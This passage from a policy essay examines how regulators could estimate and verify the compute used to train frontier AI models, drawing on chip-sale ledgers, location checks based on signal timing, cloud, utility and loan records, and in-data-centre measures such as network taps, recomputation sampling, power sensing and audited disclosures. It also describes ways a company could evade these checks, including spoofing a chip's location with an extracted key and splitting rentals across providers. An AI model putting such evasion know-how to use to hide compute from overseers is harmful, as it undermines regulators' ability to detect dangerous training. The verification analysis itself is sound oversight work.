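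Erben and colleagues recommend counting by default all computation that contributes directly to parameter updates in the deployed model, then allowing specific exclusions under clear criteria. Under this rule, the abandoned attempt does not count because nothing from it reached the deployed model, but it would count if the developer had started the final run from it. An inspector who begins from hardware therefore needs a way to tell a failed run from a useful one, and the developer's own logs are the obvious source of that information.

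Reinforcement learning used to take too little compute to matter much. Heim and Koessler knew of no large model whose fine-tuning had taken more than about 14% of its pre-training compute. Epoch AI and the DeepMind writers later estimated in their joint essay that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, against four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. At those rates, reasoning training would soon take more compute than pre-training. This growth also makes the second formula less reliable, because a published count of pre-training tokens leaves out the tokens processed in reinforcement learning. During that stage, a model writes out many attempts at a problem, at about two operations per parameter for each token, and then learns from some of them at about six.

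Distillation is the easiest way to get a misleadingly low number. A small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher", which takes far less compute than training the student to the same standard from scratch. In an early case, DistilBERT kept 97% of the ability of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. Suppose a developer trains a teacher with 3 × 10^26 operations, keeps it in-house, and sells a student that took 3 × 10^25. Counting only the student's run would put the product below 10^26, but adding all of the teacher's compute to every student would make dozens of minor models look enormous. I doubt any single convention is right for every purpose, but a regulator has to publish one, or the declarations it receives will not be comparable.

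Synthetic data raises a similar problem on a smaller scale. For Microsoft's phi-4, which relied unusually heavily on it, generating the data took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training, and much of that work was done by GPT-4o, a stronger model. Reward models, which score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, can also take a lot of compute to build, and the joint essay found that existing rules left them out.

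Deciding which model to count compute for can be difficult. Nesov suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic each keep training a single base model and release versions along the way. If so, most of the compute behind each release was already used for the one before.

The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 let a provider choose its own estimation method as long as the estimate is, in its best judgement, accurate to within 30%. That margin is tight by the standards of outside estimates, but a model reported as below the threshold of 10^25 operations could still be above it. If a provider reports 8 × 10^24 operations, for example, the true figure could be 1.04 × 10^25. Even if every estimate is within the margin, only a report below about 7.7 × 10^24 shows that the model is under the threshold. An agency could sensibly concentrate its checks on reports just above that figure.

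### Whether compute is still a useful trigger

Even an accurate estimate of training compute is only a rough guide to a model's capability. As training methods improve, the same capability takes less compute, so a fixed threshold covers fewer of the models that legislators meant it to cover. Some gains also require no training, such as those from letting a model search the web and run code.

Defenders of compute can answer that a trigger only has to find the models worth examining. Erben and colleagues would use it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time, rather than tie it to a fixed level of ability. An improvement changes such a ranking if one developer keeps it to itself, but not if every developer shares it. The seven highest estimates in Epoch AI's database are for models from OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google, while Anthropic advanced the frontier with some models below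 10^26. Missing estimates may partly explain Anthropic's absence, but they are also a problem, because nobody can rank models without comparable figures for all of them.

Defenders can also point out that efficiency gains do not help all developers equally. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In an illustration with invented numbers, a technique makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 four times as efficient. If most gains are like this, the most capable models will continue to come from the developers with the most compute. Nesov calculates that if an Anthropic model from earlier in 2026 took 3 × 10^26 operations, and new methods are three times as efficient, matching it still takes 10^26. This is a good argument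 against giving up on compute, but it does little to justify leaving the threshold where it is, since another improvement of the same size would lower the requirement to about 3 × 10^25.

Capability tests, one alternative to compute estimates, measure something much closer to the danger, but a developer can run them only once a model exists, and the results vary with the tools and effort the tester allows. Anthropic now proposes to combine measures of what finished models can do, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much of the work of building new systems is already done by AI.

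In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure, pretraining loss, which is a model's loss before any reinforcement learning. Developers would agree on common limits for this loss and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Unlike a count of operations, loss reflects improvements in method as well as in scale. OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, found that the measure had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.

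But loss doesn't measure changes made after pre-training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, so a limit on loss would have registered hardly any of the almost three years of progress between them. Similarly, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly identical loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. Kaplan also warns that a limit on pre-training alone could push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, which has its own risks. The scores are hard to compare between companies because each uses its own test text and its own way of dividing text into tokens.

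Loss is also hard to use for a regulator that cannot take the developer's word, because measuring it requires the raw pre-trained model and companies normally sell a later version. An agency could run its own secret text through the raw model, but only if the developer handed over the right one. For compute, the regulator can at least look for evidence from whoever sold the chips and supplied the electricity. This seems to me the best remaining reason to keep compute as the first filter, followed by capability tests for the models it selects and for any others that do surprisingly well in public use.

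Epoch AI and the DeepMind writers suggest attaching duties to the company instead of the model, to avoid the problems with definitions. This would also suit the available evidence, which covers a company's total compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts OpenAI's disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of data centre power at the end of 2025 into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. A separate calculation from the company's reported $16 billion of cloud spending gave a broadly similar result. In 90 days at 35% utilisation, that many chips could perform about 9 × 10^27 operations, roughly ten times the highest estimate for any single model. The total therefore cannot show how much compute each model used, but a rule about companies would not need that breakdown. The power figure is OpenAI's own, but its data centre landlords and their electricity suppliers have figures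 that it could be checked against.

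## Records held by chip sellers, cloud providers, utilities and lenders

Firms that make, ship, rent out or lend against AI chips keep records because they expect payment, as do the landlords and electricity suppliers of AI data centres. An agency can use these records to reconstruct much of a chip's history without asking the developer, although it will usually need a subpoena or similar power to get them.

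### From the factory to the data centre

A typical Nvidia chip starts in a TSMC factory in Taiwan. A manufacturer builds it into a server with several other chips, a distributor or reseller sells the server, and customs officers clear it at one or more borders. A cloud provider then installs it in a data centre, often with borrowed money.

| Who holds the record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
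|---|---|---|
| Chip manufacturer | How many chips of a design it made, and who ordered them | Whether the customer was acting for someone else |
| Server maker, distributor or reseller | Serial numbers, price, buyer and delivery address | Where the machine went after delivery |
| Customs authority | The date, declared contents and value of a shipment | Whether the declaration was true |
| Cloud provider | Which customer rented how many chips, and for how long | What the customer computed |
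| Utility | How much electricity a site used, and when | Which chips used it |
| Lender | Which chips the borrower pledged as security | How the borrower used them |
| Auditor of accounts | Whether reported spending and assets are broadly right | Anything too small to matter to investors |

Even a manufacturer can be wrong about who its customer is. Huawei allegedly obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. TSMC could have counted those chips accurately and still recorded the wrong customer. US export rules require factories to presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is a restricted data-centre chip. A November 2026 rule left factories fewer ways to rebut that presumption, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

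After leaving the factory, chips pass through several firms. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says that chip designers often do not sell to the end user and that every resale is an opportunity for smuggling. Each seller knows only its own buyer, so an agency has to combine records from several companies, often in several countries.

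The think tank CNAS (2025) proposed that companies notify the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls, whenever they export a controlled chip, re-export it or transfer its ownership. If the resulting ledger showed 50,000 chips delivered to a company whose declared data centres held 40,000, BIS could ask where the rest were.

Trade data can expose transfers that nobody would report to such a ledger. In *Covert Compute*, a study for the non-profit C4ADS, Kondi (2026) combined Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to trace routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China. Megaspeed, an importer already under US scrutiny, had brought in $4.6 billion worth. These imports do not prove that the chips went on to China, and their value is only a rough guide to the quantity. At $30,000 per chip, Megaspeed would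 have imported about 150,000 chips, but at $50,000, a plausible price if it includes the rest of the server, the total would be about 92,000.

### How many chips the records miss

Smuggling is the best available test of how complete a ledger could be. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents diverted to China by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Including undetected cases, it estimates a total of 660,000 (90% interval 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of China's total computing capacity.

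The interval is wide because nobody knows what share of smuggling goes undetected. Feldgoise notes that it makes a big difference whether that share is 50% or 90%. Given the documented cases, those shares would imply totals of 600,000 and 3 million.

Epoch AI's central estimate is that about 360,000 H100-equivalents reached China without appearing in any known case. At the 35% utilisation assumed earlier, 18,600 H100s can perform 10^26 operations in 90 days, so these chips could in principle support about 19 runs of that size at once. But they are probably scattered among many buyers, few of whom could assemble a large cluster.

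These figures come from a trade that buyers and sellers had a strong reason to hide. An American developer buying chips openly has no export ban to evade, so a ledger of its purchases should be much more complete. But even a ledger that covered 99% of two million H100-equivalents would leave out 20,000, enough for a run of 10^26 operations in three months. A ledger can therefore show that a company has more chips than it declared, but it is much weaker evidence that nobody has an undeclared cluster.

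### Timing a chip's reply

A ledger goes out of date as soon as someone moves a chip without reporting it. Regulators could detect some of these moves by measuring how long the chip takes to respond to a message.

The check starts with a trusted server in a known place, which sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns it. The signature shows that the answer came from a device holding that key, and because the number is new, nobody could have prepared the answer in advance. The server then calculates how far away the chip could be:

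Maximum distance = reply time × speed of light ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply after one millisecond puts the chip within 150 kilometres. The true distance is usually shorter, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of that speed and network equipment adds delays. An owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make the reply travel faster than light. For this reason, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 IAPS paper, describes the method as harder to fool than GPS, though less precise.

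*NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), a Voltgrid News trade report on Nvidia's location tool, gives an accuracy of about 20 miles at best. That figure is CSET's estimate for timing checks in general, not the result of a test of the tool. Voltgrid News took it from another outlet, Tech Times, which attributed it to CSET. The report cites Reuters only for a description of the tool as technology against illegal diversion.

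Locating a chip to within 20 miles is usually more than enough for export control. A chip that responds to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away and cannot be in mainland China. Precision matters more near a border, because a chip 20 miles from a server in Singapore could be in Malaysia. Matching chips to a declared training run is harder, because the check cannot reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres or show who is using the chip.

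Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips, known as "neoclouds", to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. It gave no starting date. The tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. It covers more than 100,000 chips, a small number compared with the roughly 1.7 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025.

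Accounts of how the tool works differ. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) describes it as combining server data with signal delay, whereas Voltgrid News calls it signed self-reporting. If the customer collects the data and passes it on, BIS needs some assurance that the customer cannot alter it. Voltgrid News cites Tech Times as reporting that the signing works only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, which would exclude the H100. It also cites Tech Times as reporting that a well-resourced adversary could make a chip appear to be somewhere permitted. The adversary could do this by extracting the chip's key and installing it in another machine near the server.

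It is also hard to tell why a chip doesn't respond, since it may be broken, in storage or smuggled. Avellar warns in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) that timing checks give little information during shipping and storage, before anyone has switched the chip on. US authorities have covered part of that gap by secretly placing tracking devices in shipments they considered high-risk, as Reuters reported in August 2025 and Reason recounts in *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

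Even so, timing compares well with the alternatives. The CSET researchers assessed five kinds of location check and found that only timing and physical inspection were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing did. Those results depend on assumptions about costs and smuggling rates, but with so many scenarios, one bad guess is unlikely to have produced the ranking. Avellar would use both methods, inspecting chips when a timing result looks suspicious.

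The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require location checks on exported AI chips. In November 2026 it was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). A trade association that includes Nvidia had called the Act's requirements "potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the Act, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately, but never in writing, that they could meet them. Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm this. However, its decision to require Fleet Intelligence weakens the association's objection.

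The law's effect would depend on the method officials choose. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) quotes a version that a House committee passed in March. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose a mechanism and allows periodic on-site audits instead of a timing-based method. Rehman, who has no legal training, sensibly argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, because an operator who knows the date can move the evidence. Critics at the think tank R Street also object to the legislative procedure. *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) argues that attaching the bill to defence legislation inhibits debate.

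### What a cloud provider knows about its customers

Once a chip is running in a rented data centre, the cloud provider has the most useful record of it. The provider knows who signed the contract, who pays and how many chip-hours the customer used. It can also see how the chips are connected and how much data passes between them. Thousands of closely linked chips working steadily for weeks suggest a training run, while a load that rises and falls with the working day suggests a service for users.

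A cloud provider normally cannot see the customer's model, the training data or the purpose of the work. Customers encrypt their data, and many rent whole machines on which the provider runs none of its own software. An invoice for 20,000 chips over 90 days could therefore cover one large model or fifty small ones.

The name on the contract may also belong to a shell company. Avellar recommends that exporters search company filings for hidden owners before a sale, and suggests that cloud providers could compare a customer's declared use of the chips with its known line of business. A provider ought to question a customer that describes itself as a furniture wholesaler and rents 5,000 AI chips. Searching company filings can stop a bad sale but does not show what happens to the chips afterwards.

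In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring US cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finalized the rule when the Biden administration left office a year later, and President Trump then revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement.

In November 2026 BIS issued an interim final rule on remote access to supercomputing. Since 2009 it had held that renting out computing power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). So a Chinese company could rent chips abroad that it was not allowed to buy. BIS (2026) said the new rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on shipping chips.

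Under the rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance" to companies that are headquartered, or whose parent company is headquartered, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 units, so the limit is about 758 H100s. At 35% utilisation, a cluster of that size would need about six years to reach 10^26 operations. A customer covered by the rule would have to be far above the limit to do it in a few months.

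Chip sellers now have to ask data centres about their customers, and data centres have to find out who owns those customers. But a company could rent 700 H100s from each of three unrelated providers and stay below the limit at each one. Together, the 2,100 chips could pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in about 80 days. The rule combines "linked" data centres, those networked to work as a unified whole, but a provider might not know that its customer had connected its data centre to others.

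The rule took effect on 19 November, and data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements "contestable". At the end of November, Congress had not given the rule a basis in statute, and Nvidia said it supported efforts to do so. The rule does not help identify American or European customers, so a regulator enforcing a domestic compute threshold would need a separate reporting duty.

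### Electricity bills, loans and accounts

A utility's meter can show whether a data centre was busy when its owner says it stood idle. It is less useful for estimating the size of one training run. The site in the earlier example has 100 megawatts of IT power and 144,000 H100-equivalents. If it draws 120 megawatts in total at full load, it would use about 259,000 megawatt-hours over 90 days. If the utility billed for half of that, the most the site could have computed would fall roughly by half, from 2.2 × 10^27 operations to 1.1 × 10^27, which is still eleven times California's threshold.

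Lenders have a direct interest in whether the chips exist. CoreWeave, a US cloud company, borrowed $2.3 billion in 2023 with Nvidia chips as part of the security. Such a lender usually wants a list of the equipment, the right to inspect it and a copy of the contract with the tenant whose rent will repay the loan. The loan file may therefore name the tenant, whose identity satellite analysts could only guess. Borrowers also have a reason to overstate their chip holdings to lenders and understate them to regulators. If a company pledged 30,000 chips to its bank but declared only 20,000 to the regulator, comparing the two lists could reveal the discrepancy even though the company wrote both.

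Financial auditors inspect invoices, count equipment and ask suppliers to confirm what a company owes. They look for errors large enough to mislead investors, and the cost of a training run can be smaller than that. Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion. A run of 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million at 2024 rental prices, or 0.4% of that revenue, so an auditor could approve the accounts without learning that the run took place.

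Fortune's figures come from a securities filing, which also disclosed that Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion in future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Investors can sue over a false filing, so this figure is more trustworthy than one in a press release. It is about 50 times Anthropic's annual compute bill at the early 2026 rate, so it is a guide to the company's plans but a poor measure of the chips it has now. It also omits some short contracts, which can begin and end between two filings. Anthropic blamed its operating loss that quarter mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts.

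The commitments are most useful for identifying which suppliers to ask for records. Every dollar that Anthropic has promised to a supplier should appear in that supplier's records as contracted future revenue. Published accounts usually combine many customers, so an agency would need the contracts to compare the two. The contracts should also give delivery dates and capacity, which the agency could check against the buildings visible in satellite or aerial images.

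### When the cloud provider is also an investor

Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and rent computing to it, and Microsoft has the same relationship with OpenAI. A provider in this position could lose money on both its investment and its sales if it reported its customer. Chip sellers can have similar conflicts. Nvidia has invested in CoreWeave, which buys its chips, and Nvidia also earns money on chips that resellers later divert.

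The provider's records are still useful because it needs accurate invoices to collect revenue, pay taxes and satisfy its auditor, and falsifying them would be much riskier than staying silent. An agency should therefore give more weight to invoices and usage logs from the provider's ordinary business than to a letter written for the regulator. It should also ask for chip-hours instead of dollars, since a provider that has invested in its customer may offer discounts or free credits that make a large amount of computing look small.

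When a developer is its own cloud provider, an agency can usually still ask the chip seller for records. But Google also designs many of its own AI chips, so those chips have no outside seller, and the nearest independent count is at the factory that made them.

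## Measuring workloads inside the data centre

Invoices, electricity bills and factory counts can show how many chips a company had and for how long, but not what the chips computed. To learn that, an agency with the legal right to enter a data centre has to take measurements inside.

Baker and colleagues break the task into four claims. If all of them are true, the developer cannot have broken the rules with a large amount of computing:

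1. The company used its chips for the jobs it declared.
2. Those jobs had the properties that the rules require, such as a total below 10^26 operations.
3. The declared clusters ran no other large jobs.
4. The company has no other large clusters.

Measurements inside a data centre can test everything but the last claim, which depends on satellite images, permits and sales records.

Baker and colleagues treat the overall chance of detection as roughly that of the weakest check, because a company with something to hide will falsify whichever claim the verifier checks least well. If an agency would spot a false training log 95% of the time but an undeclared job only 20% of the time, its chance of catching a careful cheat is about 20%, and better log checks will not raise it.

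The scheme is designed to detect jobs that use thousands of chips for months, and a run of 10^26 operations is well within that range. A run of 10^25 would need only about 1,860 H100s for 90 days, which is close to the smallest job the methods are designed to detect.

### An inspection, step by step

Suppose inspectors are checking 90 days of work at a site with 100,000 H100s. They first count the chips by comparing the racks with the declared inventory and reading the serial numbers of a random sample. They also seal the servers so that nobody can add, remove or rewire chips without leaving a trace. Over 90 days, that many chips provide 216 million chip-hours, and the rest of the inspection has to account for that total. The company's staff can stay with the inspectors throughout, as hosts have done for decades in nuclear arms control.

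Next, the verifier needs a record of the data that went in and out. A network tap can provide this by copying the data passing along a cable. The developer will worry that the tap could be used to steal its model, and the verifier will worry that the developer has tampered with the tap. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest a simple, open design that both sides have examined.

The tap can calculate a short code, called a hash, for each piece of data. The hash changes if anyone alters the data, and nobody can turn it back into the original. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that the verifier keep only the hashes while the developer keeps the data, so the verifier does not have to store the traffic, which would include customers' conversations.

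The developer can commit to its training records in the same way. It regularly saves a copy of the partly trained model, along with the data and code for the next stretch of training. It gives the verifier a hash of each before it learns which parts the verifier will check. If the developer later changes a record, the record will no longer match its hash.

The verifier then picks segments of the run at random. For each segment, the developer hands over the model saved at the start of the segment, with the data and code. A trusted machine repeats the calculation, and the verifier compares the result with the model saved at the end of the segment. The verifier would supply and run the machine, while the developer would protect its secrets by controlling what information left the room, ideally only a pass or fail result.

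The last step is compute accounting, which compares the declared jobs with the 216 million chip-hours available.

### How many segments to recompute

If a fraction f of the segments is false and the verifier checks n of them at random, the chance of picking at least one false segment is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If a fraction f of segments is false, each check misses with probability 1 − f, and all n checks miss with probability (1 − f)^n. With 1% of segments false and 300 samples, the chance of detection is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. A sample of 300 works about as well for a million segments as for ten thousand, so sampling is practical at very large sites. Rarer falsehoods need more checks. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that finding a false fraction of 0.1% with 96% confidence takes 3,200 checks.

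Checking a random sample of a training record's segments works well for verifying a run's total compute, because a developer that misstates the total by a wide margin has to falsify much of the record. The same checks are unlikely to catch one brief event, such as a few minutes of training on prohibited data. If one segment in 10,000 is false, 300 random checks have only a 3% chance of including it.

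The formula also holds only if recomputation detects every false segment. If it detects only half, the 95% falls to 78%. Honest segments can also fail to match, because parallel chips do not always add numbers in the same order, and the order slightly affects rounding. If one honest segment in 200 fails, a verifier who checks 300 segments has a 78% chance of at least one false alarm. Allowing a small difference reduces false alarms but makes it easier for a false segment to pass. Operators may also try to mislead inspectors, and Baker and colleagues say researchers still need to develop better tests against this.

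The cost of checking a run by recomputing a sample of its segments depends on how finely the developer divides it. Suppose one run kept the whole site busy for 90 days, performing 5.4 × 10^26 operations. If the developer divided it into 10,000 segments, each would last about 13 minutes. Recomputing 300 of them would repeat 3% of the run and cost about $11 million at 2024 rental prices. With a million segments of about eight seconds each, recomputing 300 would cost about $110,000. But the developer would have to save a copy of the model for every segment. At ten terabytes a copy, which is plausible for a model with a trillion parameters, a million copies would fill ten million terabytes. A practical scheme would use somewhere between 10,000 and a million segments.

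### Adding up the chip-hours

Suppose the company accounts for its 216 million chip-hours like this:

| Use | Chip-hours (millions) |
|---|---|
| One large training run | 130 |
| Serving customers | 50 |
| Smaller experiments | 15 |
| Idle or under repair | 10 |
| Unexplained | 11 |

At 35% utilisation, 11 million chip-hours amount to 2.7 × 10^25 operations. An official enforcing the Californian threshold could accept that gap, because it is too small to contain a run of 10^26 operations, but one enforcing the European threshold would have to ask more questions.

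The declared entries also need checking. A power meter can check the declared idle hours, because an idle chip draws much less electricity than a busy one. The training run is harder to check because no single number of chip-hours is correct for it. Chips often repeat operations during training to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run declared as 10^25 operations when the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25.

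Counting chip-hours instead of operations does not remove the difficulty. If a company declares 130 million chip-hours for a run that would have taken 100 million if done efficiently, the other 30 million could be waste or a second job of about 7.5 × 10^25 operations. Baker and colleagues would look for jobs that run more slowly than they should, draw more power than they need or have an unexpected pattern of power use. This requires the verifier to know how fast each job should run and how much power it should draw, which they also count among the unsolved problems.

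### Comparing the instruments

An agency could gather the evidence for these checks in several ways, which differ in cost and in whom the verifier has to trust.

| Method | What the verifier has to trust | Main cost | Readiness in late 2026 | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human inspection | The inspectors, the seals and the honesty of staff | Salaries and travel | Usable now | Layout and equipment |
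| Network recording | The taps, and the absence of other connections | Storing the traffic and running a secure site for recomputation | Design | Few, if the verifier sees only hashes |
| Power sensors | The sensors and the reference recordings | Up to one sensor per chip | Laboratory prototype | Few |
| Security features on chips | The chip's designer and manufacturer | Replacing insecure chips | On sale, but probably hackable | Few, unless the security fails |
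| Zero-knowledge proofs | The cryptography and the software | 72 to 94 times the normal computing | Prototype for running models, not training them | Almost none |

Cankaya and colleagues place their network taps where a data centre connects to the outside world, so a site with 100,000 chips would not need a tap on every chip. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, with comparatively cheap parts. An optical splitter would give the developer a copy of everything sent to the verifier, so the developer could check that it contained only hashes.

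Taps at the boundary are meant to stop the results of an undeclared job from leaving unnoticed, though they cannot stop the job from running. They work only if inspectors make sure there is no other connection. Taps between individual chips would give a more direct view of the work, but Baker and colleagues say that the strongest versions need redesigned hardware. Recording also conflicts with customers' privacy. The developer has to store the recorded data for as long as the verifier might ask for it, but some customers have agreements under which the AI company keeps no transcripts, so the verifier cannot recompute their conversations.

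*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports an encouraging result for power sensing. Kimpson used a coil to record 23.4 hours of the current that an AI chip drew while it was idle, training a model or running one. Kimpson then fitted a statistical model to only the permitted work, idling and running models, so that it would flag anything else. The statistical model flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in any of five ways. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

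That alarm rate would be a problem in a large data centre. If each of 100,000 chips raised a false alarm every 8.8 hours, the verifier would receive about 270,000 a day. However, the rate is uncertain because it is based on a single alarm, and a practical system could ignore alarms that did not occur on many chips at once. The reference recording matters more. When Kimpson left idle time out of it, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle time, so the mistake was obvious. But a corrupt recording can also stop the monitor from raising an alarm during hidden training, so the verifier would have to supervise the recording.

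The experiment also tested only whether training was taking place. In *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) distinguishes checking that chips run only permitted models from checking that training stays within agreed limits, which is arguably harder. A compute threshold needs the second kind of check because it permits training up to a limit. Baker and colleagues add that precise accounting might require a sensor on every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of sensors. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less precise.

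Many AI chips already have security features that could help measure workloads. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software. Confidential computing protects data while the chip processes it, and the chip can sign a statement of which program it ran. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a working deployment in which the software that runs the model starts only if the chip passes its security checks, and loads the model only if the weights match their expected hashes.

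The UK AI Security Institute has also used confidential computing in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run safety tests without exposing secrets. Confidential computing is harder to rely on in verification, because the party under suspicion owns the chip and has physical control of it. Baker and colleagues expect current versions of the technology to be hackable. They estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion if the chips proved too insecure.

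A zero-knowledge proof lets one party prove a statement without revealing anything else. In November 2026 Anthropic and academic collaborators released FlashProve, a prototype that can prove that a particular model produced a particular reply. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

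*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports results for Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model. The provider takes about 39 minutes to commit to the model's weights, and that commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. One H100 can then generate proofs for about 110 tokens a second. Checking the proof for a 1,024-token request takes about 21 seconds on a single processor thread.

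The proofs take 72 to 94 times as much computing as running the model normally, which is far too much to prove every reply. If a verifier asked for proofs of one reply in 1,000, chosen afterwards, the extra computing would be about 7 to 9%. But a valid proof gives no evidence of what the company's other chips were doing. FlashProve also comes with no guarantee that its paper, formally checked protocol and running code match exactly, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

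Inspectors and interviewers need none of this technology. Baker and colleagues describe interviews and whistleblower programmes as relatively simple, with plenty of precedents, but say their effectiveness depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal those accomplices are. A large training run usually involves many people, any of whom might talk, but a handful of people could keep a small job secret.

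### Auditing the company's own logs

In November 2026, Larsen and Dean proposed audited reports that they call verified compute allocation disclosures. These would be a quicker alternative because they start from the company's own logs.

The company would log every job's chip-hours, chip type, owner and time, along with details such as the model or data it used. Staff and AI classifiers would sort the jobs by whether they help make AI more capable. The company would also convert its different chips into a common unit and estimate how much computing capacity was idle. It might publish the totals every two weeks. In one invented example, 64% of the computing goes to capabilities research, 19% to serving customers and 7% is idle. Larsen and Dean want companies to publish these figures first in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, and later in financial filings or another channel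 where false statements carry real penalties.

Each disclosure would also describe perhaps 30 of the research projects that the company had classed as not improving capabilities, chosen at random with probability proportional to the computing each used. If 10% of the computing in that category was misclassified, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one misclassified project. If only 1% was, the chance would be 26%.

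Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every restriction on AI research needs such disclosures, because a company could otherwise do the prohibited work on unmonitored compute. This is a good reason to require a complete account of compute use, but an auditor who starts from the log needs another way to find missing entries, such as comparing the log's total with a physical count of chips.

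Larsen and Dean consider the basic version too weak to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They estimate that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%, even then. The estimate does not come from a trial, and Larsen and Dean say they are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal.

Whether an error of 6% is acceptable depends on the rule. If the error is 6% of a company's total computing, one that reported using 15% for capabilities research might be using 21%. That would seriously exceed a 15% cap, but the disclosure would still be accurate enough to distinguish the company from one that used 64%.

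The same 6% error is much too large for checking a compute threshold. OpenAI's chips could perform roughly 9 × 10^27 operations in 90 days, and 6% of that is about 5.5 × 10^26, more than five times the Californian threshold of 10^26. To check a threshold, the auditor would have to examine the individual training run, using its saved models and recomputation.

### What an agency could use now

The UN Scientific Advisory Board says verifiers can check the amount and allocation of computing now or soon. Inspectors can already count and seal chips, read electricity meters and interview staff. Cloud providers could start reporting their customers' computing using records they already keep. Avellar proposes that they do so twice a year, using the standard hardware method to estimate each customer's compute and checking the total against billed chip-hours. An auditor should examine the utilisation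 figure especially carefully, because halving it halves the reported compute without changing the bill.

Most of the other methods need further work. In June 2025 *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rated the feasibility of compute accounting as "medium" and gave a timescale of less than a year, but the power-sensing results of November 2026 still came from a prototype. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a system that could be added to existing data centres, but the paper is a working draft that invites experts to point out mistakes. David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, concludes in the 2026 overview *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites.

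A domestic regulator can manage with less stringent verification. Most of these designs are for rival states, which may have the resources of an intelligence service and answer to no common court. A company has fewer ways to hide a large project and faces penalties at home if it lies. A regulator could therefore start with physical counts, billing records and a trial of recomputation at one willing developer, and accept some imperfections that would be unacceptable in a treaty.

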